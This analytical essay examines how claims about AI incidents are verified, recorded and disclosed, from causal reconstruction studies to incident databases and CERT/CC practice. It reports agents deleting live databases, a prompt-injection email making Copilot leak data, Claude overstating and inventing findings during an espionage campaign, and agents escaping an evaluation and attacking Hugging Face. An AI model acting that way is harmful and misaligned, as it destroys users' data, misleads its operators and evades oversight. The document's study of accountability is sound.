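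Developers can misuse the same statistics. If the true error rate were 2 per cent, twice the stated figure, a test of 300 questions would produce nine or more errors only about 15 per cent of the time, so finding fewer than nine doesn't show that the model meets its stated rate. Cattell and colleagues warn that a company may reject a valid report by insisting that its system is performing within normal limits that no outsider can check. The questions must also be the kind the model card describes, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate on ordinary questions can have a far higher rate on prompts designed to trick it.

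### Would it have happened anyway?

People who agree on what a system did may still disagree about whether it caused the harm. Lawyers apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would have occurred without the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues built ROGUE-AI to apply this test to public reports about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. ROGUE-AI builds an offline copy of the reported situation and a second copy that lacks only the cause blamed in the report, then runs agents several times in each.

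One of their cases is from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. According to the public account, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In the first copy of the incident, an agent fixes a small bug, and running the usual tests wipes the live records. In the second, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of their runs in the first copy and in none of 15 runs in the second, which is good evidence that the shared database was dangerous.

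Across 108 reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1 per cent of runs without it. Wang and colleagues put their overall success rate at 89 per cent. This figure is generous because it includes incidents that only older or weaker models reproduced and others that were reproduced after changes to the set-up. In the main runs, the five models reproduced 57 of the 108, and in 32 the difference between runs with and without the suspected cause was statistically significant. Results also depend on who rebuilds the incident. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets of reconstructions agreed on only 6.

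No model caused the harm in 12 of the reconstructions, including a cloud-operations version of the Kiro deletion. This does not vindicate Amazon, because a failed replication does not show that a report is false, as Wang and colleagues stress. In cases like Kiro's, public accounts describe the destructive command but little of the session before it.

ROGUE-AI also keeps the agent and removes the hazard. Testing Amazon's argument that the outage could have happened without Kiro requires removing the agent instead. Amazon is well placed to run that trial by giving a group of engineers the same problem and permissions and counting how many delete the environment.

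### When the system is an agent

Evidence about a chatbot may consist of one question and one answer. An agent can take hundreds of steps, use other programs and hand parts of the job to other agents, and the failure may have occurred at any point. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need when an attacker has compromised an agent. The list includes everything the agent had read, changes to its stored memory, each tool it used, its messages to other agents, and the identity under which it took each action. Most of this would be as useful after an accident.

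Identity would matter in the Kiro case because the agent reportedly shared the engineer's permissions. If a log records only the account name, nobody can tell whether the agent or the engineer deleted the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues also separate the freedom an agent has by design from the freedom it had during the incident. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that describes its design and does not establish whether it asked during the incident.

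The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify which details of tool use, memory or delegation they must contain. Six months may also be too short, because an attacker who gradually corrupts an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer. A compromised agent may also alter its own logs, so Pustozerova and colleagues want tamper-resistant storage. A drawback of more logging is that the records may contain personal data and trade secrets.

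Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, describes how confidentiality clauses typically stop companies from seeing each other's data. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it, and a third connected it to a customer's files. No single company can trace the fault alone, and each can plausibly blame the others.

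The cause of a weakness can remain unclear even after the weakness is confirmed. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues explain that outsiders still can't tell whether the model misclassified the hidden instructions as a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures might need different fixes.

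Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, classify EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer, but they count the Replit deletion as realised harm. They give a source and a supporting quotation for each of their 487 records but do not present these as proof. They mark 113 records, nearly a quarter, as debatable on what part the AI played, such as whether it acted or a person acted on its output.

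### Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign

Amazon played down its AI's role in an outage, whereas Anthropic did roughly the opposite in November 2025, when it announced that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

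Anthropic based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of activity. At the peak there were thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person to type. Claude received much more data than it produced as text, which suggested to Anthropic that it was analysing stolen files and not writing explanations for a human. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work.

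Anthropic's report gave outsiders little to check. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often humans had stepped in. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

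Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in the same CyberScoop article that the company had given the indicators to organisations with which it has information-sharing agreements and did not want to publish them. He also conceded that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and called this the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but said it was "not fully automatic".

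Klein supported the attribution by citing overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could use their own, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed.

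The claim that someone used Claude to break into computers is fairly credible, since Anthropic was admitting that an attacker had got past its safeguards. The percentage claim is weaker because it depends on what counts as work. Measured by time alone, the AI did between 86 and 99 per cent of the work in the example above, but that excludes building the framework. A rate of several requests per second proves that software was sending them, but an ordinary network scanner can also send requests that fast. To show that Claude was making the decisions, Anthropic would have to let someone read the transcripts. The attribution is hard to judge, because activity during office hours is weak evidence and the public can't examine the overlaps with earlier groups.

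Public catalogues have described the campaign cautiously. MITRE lists it in its ATT&CK catalogue and describes the attacker as having a "likely China nexus". The AI Incident Database includes a copy of an Ars Technica article about researchers who doubted the autonomy claim (*Report 6647*) under an incident whose title contains the word "Reportedly". CyberScoop began its article by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches.

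Outside access to AI agents' records can reveal how an incident happened. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Wang and colleagues, the independent research organisation METR read the agents' messages and transcripts. It could therefore report that agents with an impossible task had opened a message board to ask for help, that about 1,200 agents used it, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

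Wang and colleagues then tested the first step themselves. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 agents that could not finish their task posted on it to ask for help. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of 70 agents posted. The researchers could not reproduce the escape, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

### How much proof, and who should provide it

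A claim is plausible if it fits the known facts and nothing rules it out. It is more likely than not if the evidence puts it above even odds, the usual standard in civil courts. It is demonstrated if someone has ruled out the realistic alternatives. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used a cut-off close to "more likely than not", though their evidence was often a single post.

Different claims about the same event can meet different standards. Kiro more likely than not carried out the deletion, since four people said so and Amazon did not deny it. It is only plausible that the outage would not have happened without Kiro. In the espionage case, the intrusions more likely than not happened, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is plausible.

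Controlled tests are easy to over-interpret. ROGUE-AI can show that a shared database leads agents to delete live records, but not that a shared database caused the deletion at Replit, just as a trial can show that a drug causes rashes without showing that it caused one patient's rash. Establishing the cause of a particular incident still requires the logs, or at least good evidence that the test matched the real conditions.

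A plausible claim is enough for an archive entry, but a public finding against a company should require at least that the claim is more likely than not to be true, and a large fine should require stronger proof. These standards help little if someone reporting an incident can't get the evidence. The Future Society's summary notes that most legal systems require the injured person to prove that a particular company was careless, which is nearly impossible when the harm arose from decisions by several companies. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped by creating a presumption of causation, but withdrew it in early 2025.

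Cattell and colleagues argue that a company should not be the sole judge of a report, especially when only the company can verify it. They propose an independent panel that could see confidential data. The burden of proof should therefore move during a case. The reporter should first have to make the claim plausible with details an ordinary user can provide: the product, the date, the text and the harm. After that, whoever holds the logs should have to show them to the adjudicator or explain why they can't. If the company has the logs and refuses to show them, the adjudicator can reasonably assume that they would support the reporter. A regulator with legal powers may be able to demand the logs.

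Missing logs should count heavily against a company that deleted them after a complaint, but not against one that deleted them on its normal schedule before anyone complained. Penalizing routine deletion would push companies to keep everyone's conversations indefinitely. Because the default retention period can be as short as 30 days, an adjudicator who receives a plausible report should first ask every company involved to preserve its records.

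Shifting the burden could invite invented complaints, which take the company time to investigate. Asking for details that the company can check quickly would stop many of them. For example, users who send OpenAI feedback can include a conversation identifier, which lets the company find the matching logs. The company would find no logs for an invented conversation.

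## Volunteer editors who record claims without ruling on them

Editors of public incident databases can't make a company preserve a log or hand one over. They work from news stories, court filings and company statements, which often don't settle a dispute. The editors of the AI Incident Database therefore record that someone has made a claim and leave others to determine whether it is true. But they still choose which claims to record and how to word them, and a company that denies an incident has reason to care about both choices.

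The AI Incident Database names two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who also wrote its current guide. Anyone may submit a report, and the editors ask for doubtful cases too. The site credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents and the next named person with 93, so the person who finds a story often also decides whether it belongs. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The number of separate incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they find that two entries describe the same event.

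### The five questions

Under the October 2026 guide, an editor asks five questions about a new story. Does it describe a specific event? Was an AI system involved? Did that system help cause the harm? Did anyone suffer harm or nearly suffer it? Is the evidence adequate? If any answer is no, editors normally keep the story out of the incident collection, though they may still file it as an issue, the database's term for a hazard.

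Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about whether AI caused the Kiro outage. Atherton and McGregor apply the but-for test to such questions. One of their examples of a story that fails the test involves a company that collected employee data for an AI programme and leaked it through ordinary access controls, so AI did not expose the data. Amazon similarly blamed the Kiro outage on "misconfigured access controls", but in that case the agent apparently did the deleting.

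Amazon might have done better to dispute whether the event caused enough harm to qualify. The threshold is low, since a court filing that a lawyer had to correct or an account that a company wrongly suspended can qualify. But Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary outages, however many users complain, unless the outage had a serious effect such as interrupting emergency care. Losing a cost dashboard for thirteen hours hardly meets that standard. The editors could reply that wiping a working environment is itself damage, whatever customers noticed. They created the Kiro entry six months before the current guide appeared, and the guide does not require them to re-examine old entries.

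A near miss counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, that usually isn't near harm, because the safeguard worked as designed. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply to AI agents that need a person's approval. Suppose an engineer refuses an agent's request to delete a database. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and the procedures they follow, so a company could argue that the engineer was part of the safeguard. A reporter could just as reasonably argue that she intervened from outside the system.

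One source that supports the essential event is enough evidence. For the main source, Atherton and McGregor prefer public documents such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures. Independent reports with clear sourcing come next, then specialist or local reports with facts found nowhere else. A first-hand social media post is acceptable only when there is no other direct evidence. They add that official documents can be "self-protective about responsibility". A company's account of an outage may therefore be the best source on what it changed afterwards but a poor source on who was at fault.

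If people dispute whether AI was involved, the editor can add a short note attributing the claim to its source. These notes are optional, and the title and description have to make sense without them.

### Verdicts taken from other people

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to word each entry according to the status of the claim. For an accusation in the press or a pending lawsuit, editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly". Once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, they may state the finding directly. If a company admits an event but denies wrongdoing, they state the admitted part plainly and hedge the rest. If a company settles without an admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as "alleged".

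The editors thus take their findings from bodies that have heard both sides, which is wise because the editors are two people with no access to evidence. The weakness is that many disputes never get a ruling. If a company settles, the claim against it stays "alleged" indefinitely, whether the company wanted to avoid legal costs or hide a real fault.

The rules also favour accusers in one respect, because they specify what to write when a court finds against a company but not when it finds in the company's favour. The closest instruction covers later reporting that undermines a central part of the story, such as news that someone forged a forensic report. Editors should then revise the entry, and may have to reclassify or remove it if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved. This instruction may or may not cover a verdict that the plaintiff failed to prove her case.

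Hedging is also so common that readers learn little from it. Most of the 148 titles that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 contain at least one of these words, and several contain two. The hedging is inconsistent too. Two entries are about lawyers whom courts punished over invented citations, but one title has "Reportedly Sanctioned" and the other has only "Sanctioned". Readers have to open the sources to judge how strong a claim is.

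### A stroke after sinus surgery

A medical case shows what the five questions can and cannot settle. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) concerns a patient who allegedly suffered a damaged carotid artery and a stroke on the day of a sinus operation in Texas in May 2023. The surgeon reportedly used TruDi, a navigation system that shows where the instruments are inside the patient's head. The patient sued, alleging that the system's AI contributed to unsafe guidance. TruDi's maker, Acclarent, and its later buyer, Integra LifeSciences, denied that any evidence linked the AI to her injuries.

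Three of the questions are easy to answer. The entry gives a date, a place and an operation, and a stroke is plainly harm. Acclarent itself announced in October 2021 that it had added AI to TruDi, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), an entry about another patient's stroke.

The entry has two articles attached, but the second, from the website Futurism, draws on the first, a Reuters investigation. The entry therefore has only one piece of original reporting and a link to the court case, which is enough under the guide.

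The causal question is much harder, because Acclarent added AI to an existing product and answering it requires knowing whether the older software would also have misled the surgeon. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 10 injuries in reports about TruDi from late 2021 to November 2025. But Reuters also said that such reports to the US Food and Drug Administration are not meant to determine causes, and that the AI's role was unclear.

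The database lists the case because the lawsuit alleges that AI helped cause the harm. An editor who insisted on settling whether it did would have to leave the case out. In a contested case, the third question therefore becomes whether a credible source claims that AI helped cause the harm. That is a fair test for an archive of allegations, but researchers who count such entries as events that AI caused are assuming what the companies deny.

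The entry is worded carefully. Its title is that the system "Was Alleged to Have Contributed to Patient's Stroke", and its description includes both the accusation and the companies' denial. The editors also toned down the other TruDi entry. An earlier version described the system as alleged "to Have Misguided Sinus Surgery", but the newer title mentions only an alleged contribution to the stroke. The revision may have been routine, but it removed a specific claim about what the software did.

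Careful wording protects the surgeon less. Both entries name him as the alleged deployer of a system that harmed a patient, although a court filing in the other patient's case describes him as a non-party. People who search for his name may not give the word "Alleged" much weight.

If a court rules for the patient, the editors can state the finding in the title. If the companies settle without admitting anything, the entry will probably change little.

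### Where editors and models disagree

The TruDi case illustrates one of four recurring difficulties that Paeth and colleagues found in their 2024 review of the database. They looked for incidents that strained the editing rules, so their review doesn't show how often these difficulties arise.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the harm continued after the accusations, when many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family, and the choice would make an enormous difference to the count.

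Other systems repeat the same failure, so even a small rate of false answers from a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people. A third group of harms falls on society and may not be visible in any one person's experience. For example, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, and nobody in that case is well placed to complain.

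The last difficulty is missing information, which outsiders may be unable to access or which may no longer exist. Paeth and colleagues include causation here because it depends on what would have happened without the system. They expect information to remain missing even where the law requires companies to report.

Their remedies are mostly ways of recording doubt. Editors can group similar events as variants of one known incident when a failure repeats. Specialist databases can handle subjects that need expertise, such as political deepfakes. One of the two classification schemes they studied covers the technical causes of failure. Annotators using it mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage that supports it. Annotators had applied that scheme to 188 incidents and the other, which covers types of harm, to 214.

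Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task. They give no figure for how often annotators agreed. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that the database hosts several schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

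Later studies do report how much coders agree. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had three people tag five incidents. It measured overlap as the number of labels coders shared divided by the number any of them used, so identical choices would score 1. The three averaged 0.71, while ChatGPT's overlap with them was only about 0.55.

A model did better than that in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classified how organisations responded to incidents. Two annotators' classifications overlapped by 0.66, and the model's overlapped with theirs by 0.76 and 0.81. The studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely. A model can also agree with two people more than they agree with each other by choosing the most conventional reading, which may be wrong. And a good average can hide poor agreement in some categories. On whether a response included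 protections against conflicts of interest, the annotators' agreement was 0.17 on a scale where chance alone gives zero.

People seem to agree more easily about harm than about its cause. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed, and the paper presents its findings about failures as provisional.

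Severity is also difficult to rate. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to classify the whole AI Incident Database. His spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of the model's severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. He had the model rate severity from only a list of the reported harms, because journalists' commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications.

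All this work starts with events that somebody has already accepted as incidents. It doesn't show whether two editors would admit the same disputed story, and admission matters more to an accused company than the label the story gets afterwards. A fair test would give several trained editors the same hundred disputed stories and compare their decisions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) argues that some listed incidents might not qualify under other definitions, and recommends regular audits to check whether entries meet the stated criteria.

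### Software in Paris, a spreadsheet for controversies

The OECD uses language models to make the decision for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 19,027 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. That is nearly 12 times the AI Incident Database's numbering in July, but the monitor includes hazards and collects news automatically, so the ratio is weak evidence of which is more complete.

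The OECD takes its news from Event Registry, a service that groups articles about the same event. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

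Going by the majority of articles is a poor way to settle a disputed fact. Ten outlets may repeat the same accusation while one reporter investigates and finds that AI had nothing to do with it, and most of the articles would still support the accusation.

In November 2026, a 12-hour Microsoft outage hit Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft denied that AI had caused the failure. The OECD's monitor noted the denial in its explanation but still classified the outage as an AI incident, on the grounds that Copilot had malfunctioned as part of it and that it had caused serious harm. If Microsoft is right, the outage affected Copilot but was not caused by it, and the AI Incident Database's causal test would exclude the outage however much disruption it caused.

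The two also differ on studies. When a company found that chatbots often recommended fake shopping sites, the monitor listed the finding as an incident. Atherton and McGregor would normally file such a study as an issue unless it identified particular events.

Corrections are a bigger problem. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and software writes the summary when the event enters the monitor. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If a company publishes a thorough investigation two weeks later, the original accusation may therefore remain unchanged and the company may gain a second entry. The methodology includes no procedure for a named company to object. The OECD says that listing an event is not an endorsement. It also plans to accept submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help.

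AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, leaves the decision to people. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019. beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative* described its public spreadsheet as having more than 1,000 entries. Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC takes submissions from the public.

AIAAIC's definition is harder for a company to contest. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as covering "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, with actual or potential harm. Because potential harm counts, a company can't show that an event falls outside the definition just by proving that nobody was harmed. That suits a collection of controversies, since a false accusation can still be controversial. But anyone who merges AIAAIC's entries with those of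 a stricter database will be counting different kinds of things together.

### Newsworthy claims and the right of reply

Critics of these databases mainly complain that records built on press coverage favour dramatic stories and that the companies named in them get no formal chance to respond.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, the databases' own staff acknowledge that relying on news reports favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. They also write that a rising count is ambiguous, because it may mean that AI is causing more harm each time people use it, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention.

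Their own example shows that the number of entries can be a poor measure of how many harmful events occurred. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Of the 12 entries, six described individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many users. Nearly all of the increase must come from the composite accounts.

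A high count for one company is just as hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent, but warned that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A long list of articles under an entry doesn't show that the claim is important either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific submitter often adds many of the articles, and one such submitter said they stopped when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time.

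Editors can correct some of this bias by looking for neglected stories. After election deepfakes drew his attention to Kosovo, Atherton searched its local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. His search produced at least a dozen new entries in three months. Targeted searches like this make the archive more complete but distort its statistics, and Atherton warned readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs in Kosovo.

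The bias matters most for people whose claims have had no publicity. The AI Incident Database records only what is already public, so someone whose only evidence is a private transcript must first publish it or persuade a reporter to. Even a good archive of press reports is no substitute for someone who will hear that person's complaint.

The second complaint is about half right. The editors include denials, as they did for Amazon and Acclarent, and a company can publish its own account and submit it as a report. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add sources that offer a substantially different perspective, and warn them against accepting weak allegations that fit the editors' existing views of a company. Each entry has buttons for adding a response and for viewing its history, so outsiders can check some of what the editors changed.

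But the response button does not give a company a right to reply that an incident never happened, because the guide defines a response as a concrete action taken because of the incident, such as a recall, an apology or an internal review. The database's contact page offers an email address for collaboration and an issue tracker for its software. The guide sets no deadline for answering an objection, does not require editors to give written reasons for refusing one, and provides no appeal to anyone other than the editors.

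The editors decide which claims to include by judging whether a source is credible, whether the harm is serious enough and whether AI probably made a difference. Their best defence for working without a court's procedures is that they don't rule on claims, but this is only partly convincing because each of those judgements can be wrong.

A modest fix would be for the editors to add a dated field for replies from anyone an entry names, and to give a short written reason whenever they refuse a correction. Contacting every company before publication would be harder, since Atherton and McGregor added 148 entries in three months, and a firm with a large legal department could take up much of their time with correspondence. The field would help people like the surgeon in Texas most, because a company the size of Amazon can already get its denial into the news.

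## Emergency response teams and disclosure coordinators

A person whose only evidence of an AI incident is a private transcript needs somewhere to send it, preferably before the claim attracts press attention. In computer security, response teams and disclosure coordinators have often received such reports since 1988. They accept unpublished claims. They can influence companies but can't order them to act.

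### Two worms and what came of them

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Within hours it had reached an estimated 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how university researchers worked for two days by email and telephone to stop it. They sometimes wondered whether a patch was really a virus, or whether the person on the line was really from MIT, but they managed because enough of them knew each other.

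That arrangement was fragile. Within days, two people who had helped with the response, Scherlis and Squires, sent a confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the network. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, recounts that they proposed a team on duty around the clock. The Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), began on 14 November at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

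The team took its first call on the night of 6 December and had four part-time staff by the end of the first week. Some of the early staff knew nothing about security. Mark Zajicek, an electrical engineer, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to colleagues who could judge it. Most of the staff had not been part of the group that stopped the worm, so callers had to trust the office rather than the person on the phone, as they would with a new desk for AI incidents.

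One team was not enough to handle another worm, WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), which spread through DECnet, a separate international network, in October 1989. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently and made small errors, so they didn't realise they were all studying the same program. In response, CERT/CC and ten other teams set up a "CERT System" in 1990, which became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. FIRST still cites the worm as a reason it exists.

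To join FIRST, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. It had to say whom it served, how to reach it and how it handled incidents. FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992) describes members that "work together voluntarily", and FIRST "exercises no authority" over how they run themselves. It can suspend a member, as it did with Huawei in 2019, but it can't overrule a member's decisions.

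According to CERT-FR, the French government's response team, FIRST's members include companies' own product security teams as well as teams that handle incidents for others. The team that reports a problem and the team that denies it may therefore both be members. Shared membership makes it easier for them to talk, but it would make FIRST an awkward judge of their dispute.

CERT/CC could choose which cases to take and what to publish under its own name, and FIRST could choose its members. Neither could demand a company's records, order a repair or fine anyone.

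From 1997, research networks funded EuroCERT, a pilot project to put a coordinator above Europe's response teams. Some teams found it too top-down and saw it as a competitor. The teams never agreed whether it should pass on messages or work on incidents itself, and it closed in September 1999. Its more modest successor, Trusted Introducer, launched in 2000 and lasted. It checks whether a team follows agreed practices, and had accredited 48 teams by 2006. Accreditation covers how a team works, so a team with excellent procedures may still be wrong about a particular incident.

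Moira West-Brown and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped build these networks, concluded in 1999 that no single organisation was likely to win every nation's trust. The same is probably true of AI, so a plan for one world body to rule on AI incidents would need a good answer to the objections that ended EuroCERT.

### From a private report to a public note

Coordinated disclosure means telling the supplier first and publishing later. The finder and the supplier can do it between themselves. When they need help, the procedure in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* goes roughly like this:

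1. The finder sends CERT/CC a report and asks for help, often because the supplier has stopped answering.
2. CERT/CC analyses the report, tries to verify it and decides whether to take the case.
3. If it takes the case, it contacts the supplier and passes on the finder's name, unless the finder objects.
4. A 45-day clock starts with the first attempt at contact. The supplier investigates and, with luck, writes a fix.
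5. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC shows both sides a draft of its public note.
6. CERT/CC publishes the note, and the supplier and the finder typically publish their own accounts.

CERT/CC does not need a supplier's agreement to disclose a weakness, even if the supplier denies that it exists. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the case becomes public after 45 days whether or not there is a patch. CERT/CC invites a statement from the supplier, authenticates it and posts it, even when the supplier disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment. If a supplier that can assign CVE numbers to its own products refuses to assign one, CERT/CC can assign it instead.

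A supplier with a good case can still persuade CERT/CC, which has the final say over what appears on its site and sometimes decides not to publish. Evidence that the finder misread the code would be an excellent reason not to publish, and much more persuasive than a bare denial, because a wrong note would damage the reputation CERT/CC depends on.

CERT/CC decides whether to take a case and whether to publish, and both decisions look like rulings. It chooses cases by the scope and severity of the problem and by whether it can help, so a refusal does not mean that the claim is false, though the finder may take it that way. The policy provides no appeal against either decision. A finder whose case is refused can still approach the supplier, as CERT/CC recommends, and then publish alone.

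### A deadline instead of a verdict

Until 2000, CERT/CC generally kept a vulnerability quiet until the supplier had a fix, so a supplier could delay publication indefinitely by denying the problem. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish after 45 days whether or not there was a fix, which removed most of the benefit of denial (CERT/CC, 2000). A supplier that knows the claim is true now does better to spend the time on a fix, since it will look worse if the problem is published without one, while a supplier that thinks the claim is false has 45 days to show why.

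CERT/CC doesn't need to hold a hearing because its readers can check the claim. A note about a weakness in a router reaches administrators who own that router, and some of them will test for the weakness. If CERT/CC is wrong, they are likely to notice, and people will take its next note less seriously.

The method is weaker when both sides agree on what the software does but disagree about whether that counts as a weakness. No test can settle that, so readers are left with two opinions, and they will usually side with CERT/CC because it chose to publish. In practice, publishing works as a ruling, but the policy does not state how sure CERT/CC has to be before publishing.

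Other organisations set different deadlines. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives suppliers 120 days to fix a problem or publish an advisory. Google's Project Zero, which looks for weaknesses in Google's and other companies' products, is known for a 90-day default. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) cites a shorter maximum of 14 days for problems disclosed to the security mailing lists for open-source software.

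CERT/CC concedes that 45 days is "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization", but argues that a shorter one wouldn't help. It lets suppliers negotiate the deadline, and may publish early if it has significant evidence that attackers are already using the weakness. It allows more time when the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

### The case for publishing at once

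Supporters of full disclosure thought a finder should publish everything immediately, because users can't defend themselves against a problem they haven't heard of and suppliers rarely hurry until they are embarrassed. Their main meeting place was the mailing list Bugtraq, where CERT/CC announced its new policy.

Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a supplier's fix helps attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also sympathised with CERT/CC, which would annoy one camp or the other whatever it did. Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the new policy to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure. Corey Cohen of CERT/CC said it had more to do with publishing a wider range of information.

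CERT/CC replies that announcing a weakness nobody is exploiting may do more harm than good, because attackers also read announcements. But a publication deadline gives finders a reason to wait. If no responsible body will publish, frustrated finders release the details themselves to pressure the supplier, often with working attack code.

Waiting before disclosure works well when only the finder knows about a weakness, but poorly when attackers have already found it, so CERT/CC shortens the wait in those cases. AI has made it more likely that attackers already know. Linux developers have seen several researchers find the same bug on the same day, and when that happens attackers may well have found it too, so a deadline that was reasonable in 2000 may now be too long.

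The argument for secrecy hardly applies to many AI incidents. It does apply to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. As with a software weakness, anyone who reads about it can use it, so it makes sense to give the developer time before disclosure. But when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, disclosure helps patients a good deal and gives attackers nothing to use. The company should have a chance to check the claim and reply, which might take a week or two, but a longer delay would mostly protect the company.

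### Carnegie Mellon's AI response team

In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon University announced a sister team to CERT/CC for AI in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team, known as AISIRT, had started work that August. It set out to deal with weaknesses in AI systems used by defence and national security organisations. It has sponsors in the US Defense and Homeland Security Departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*.

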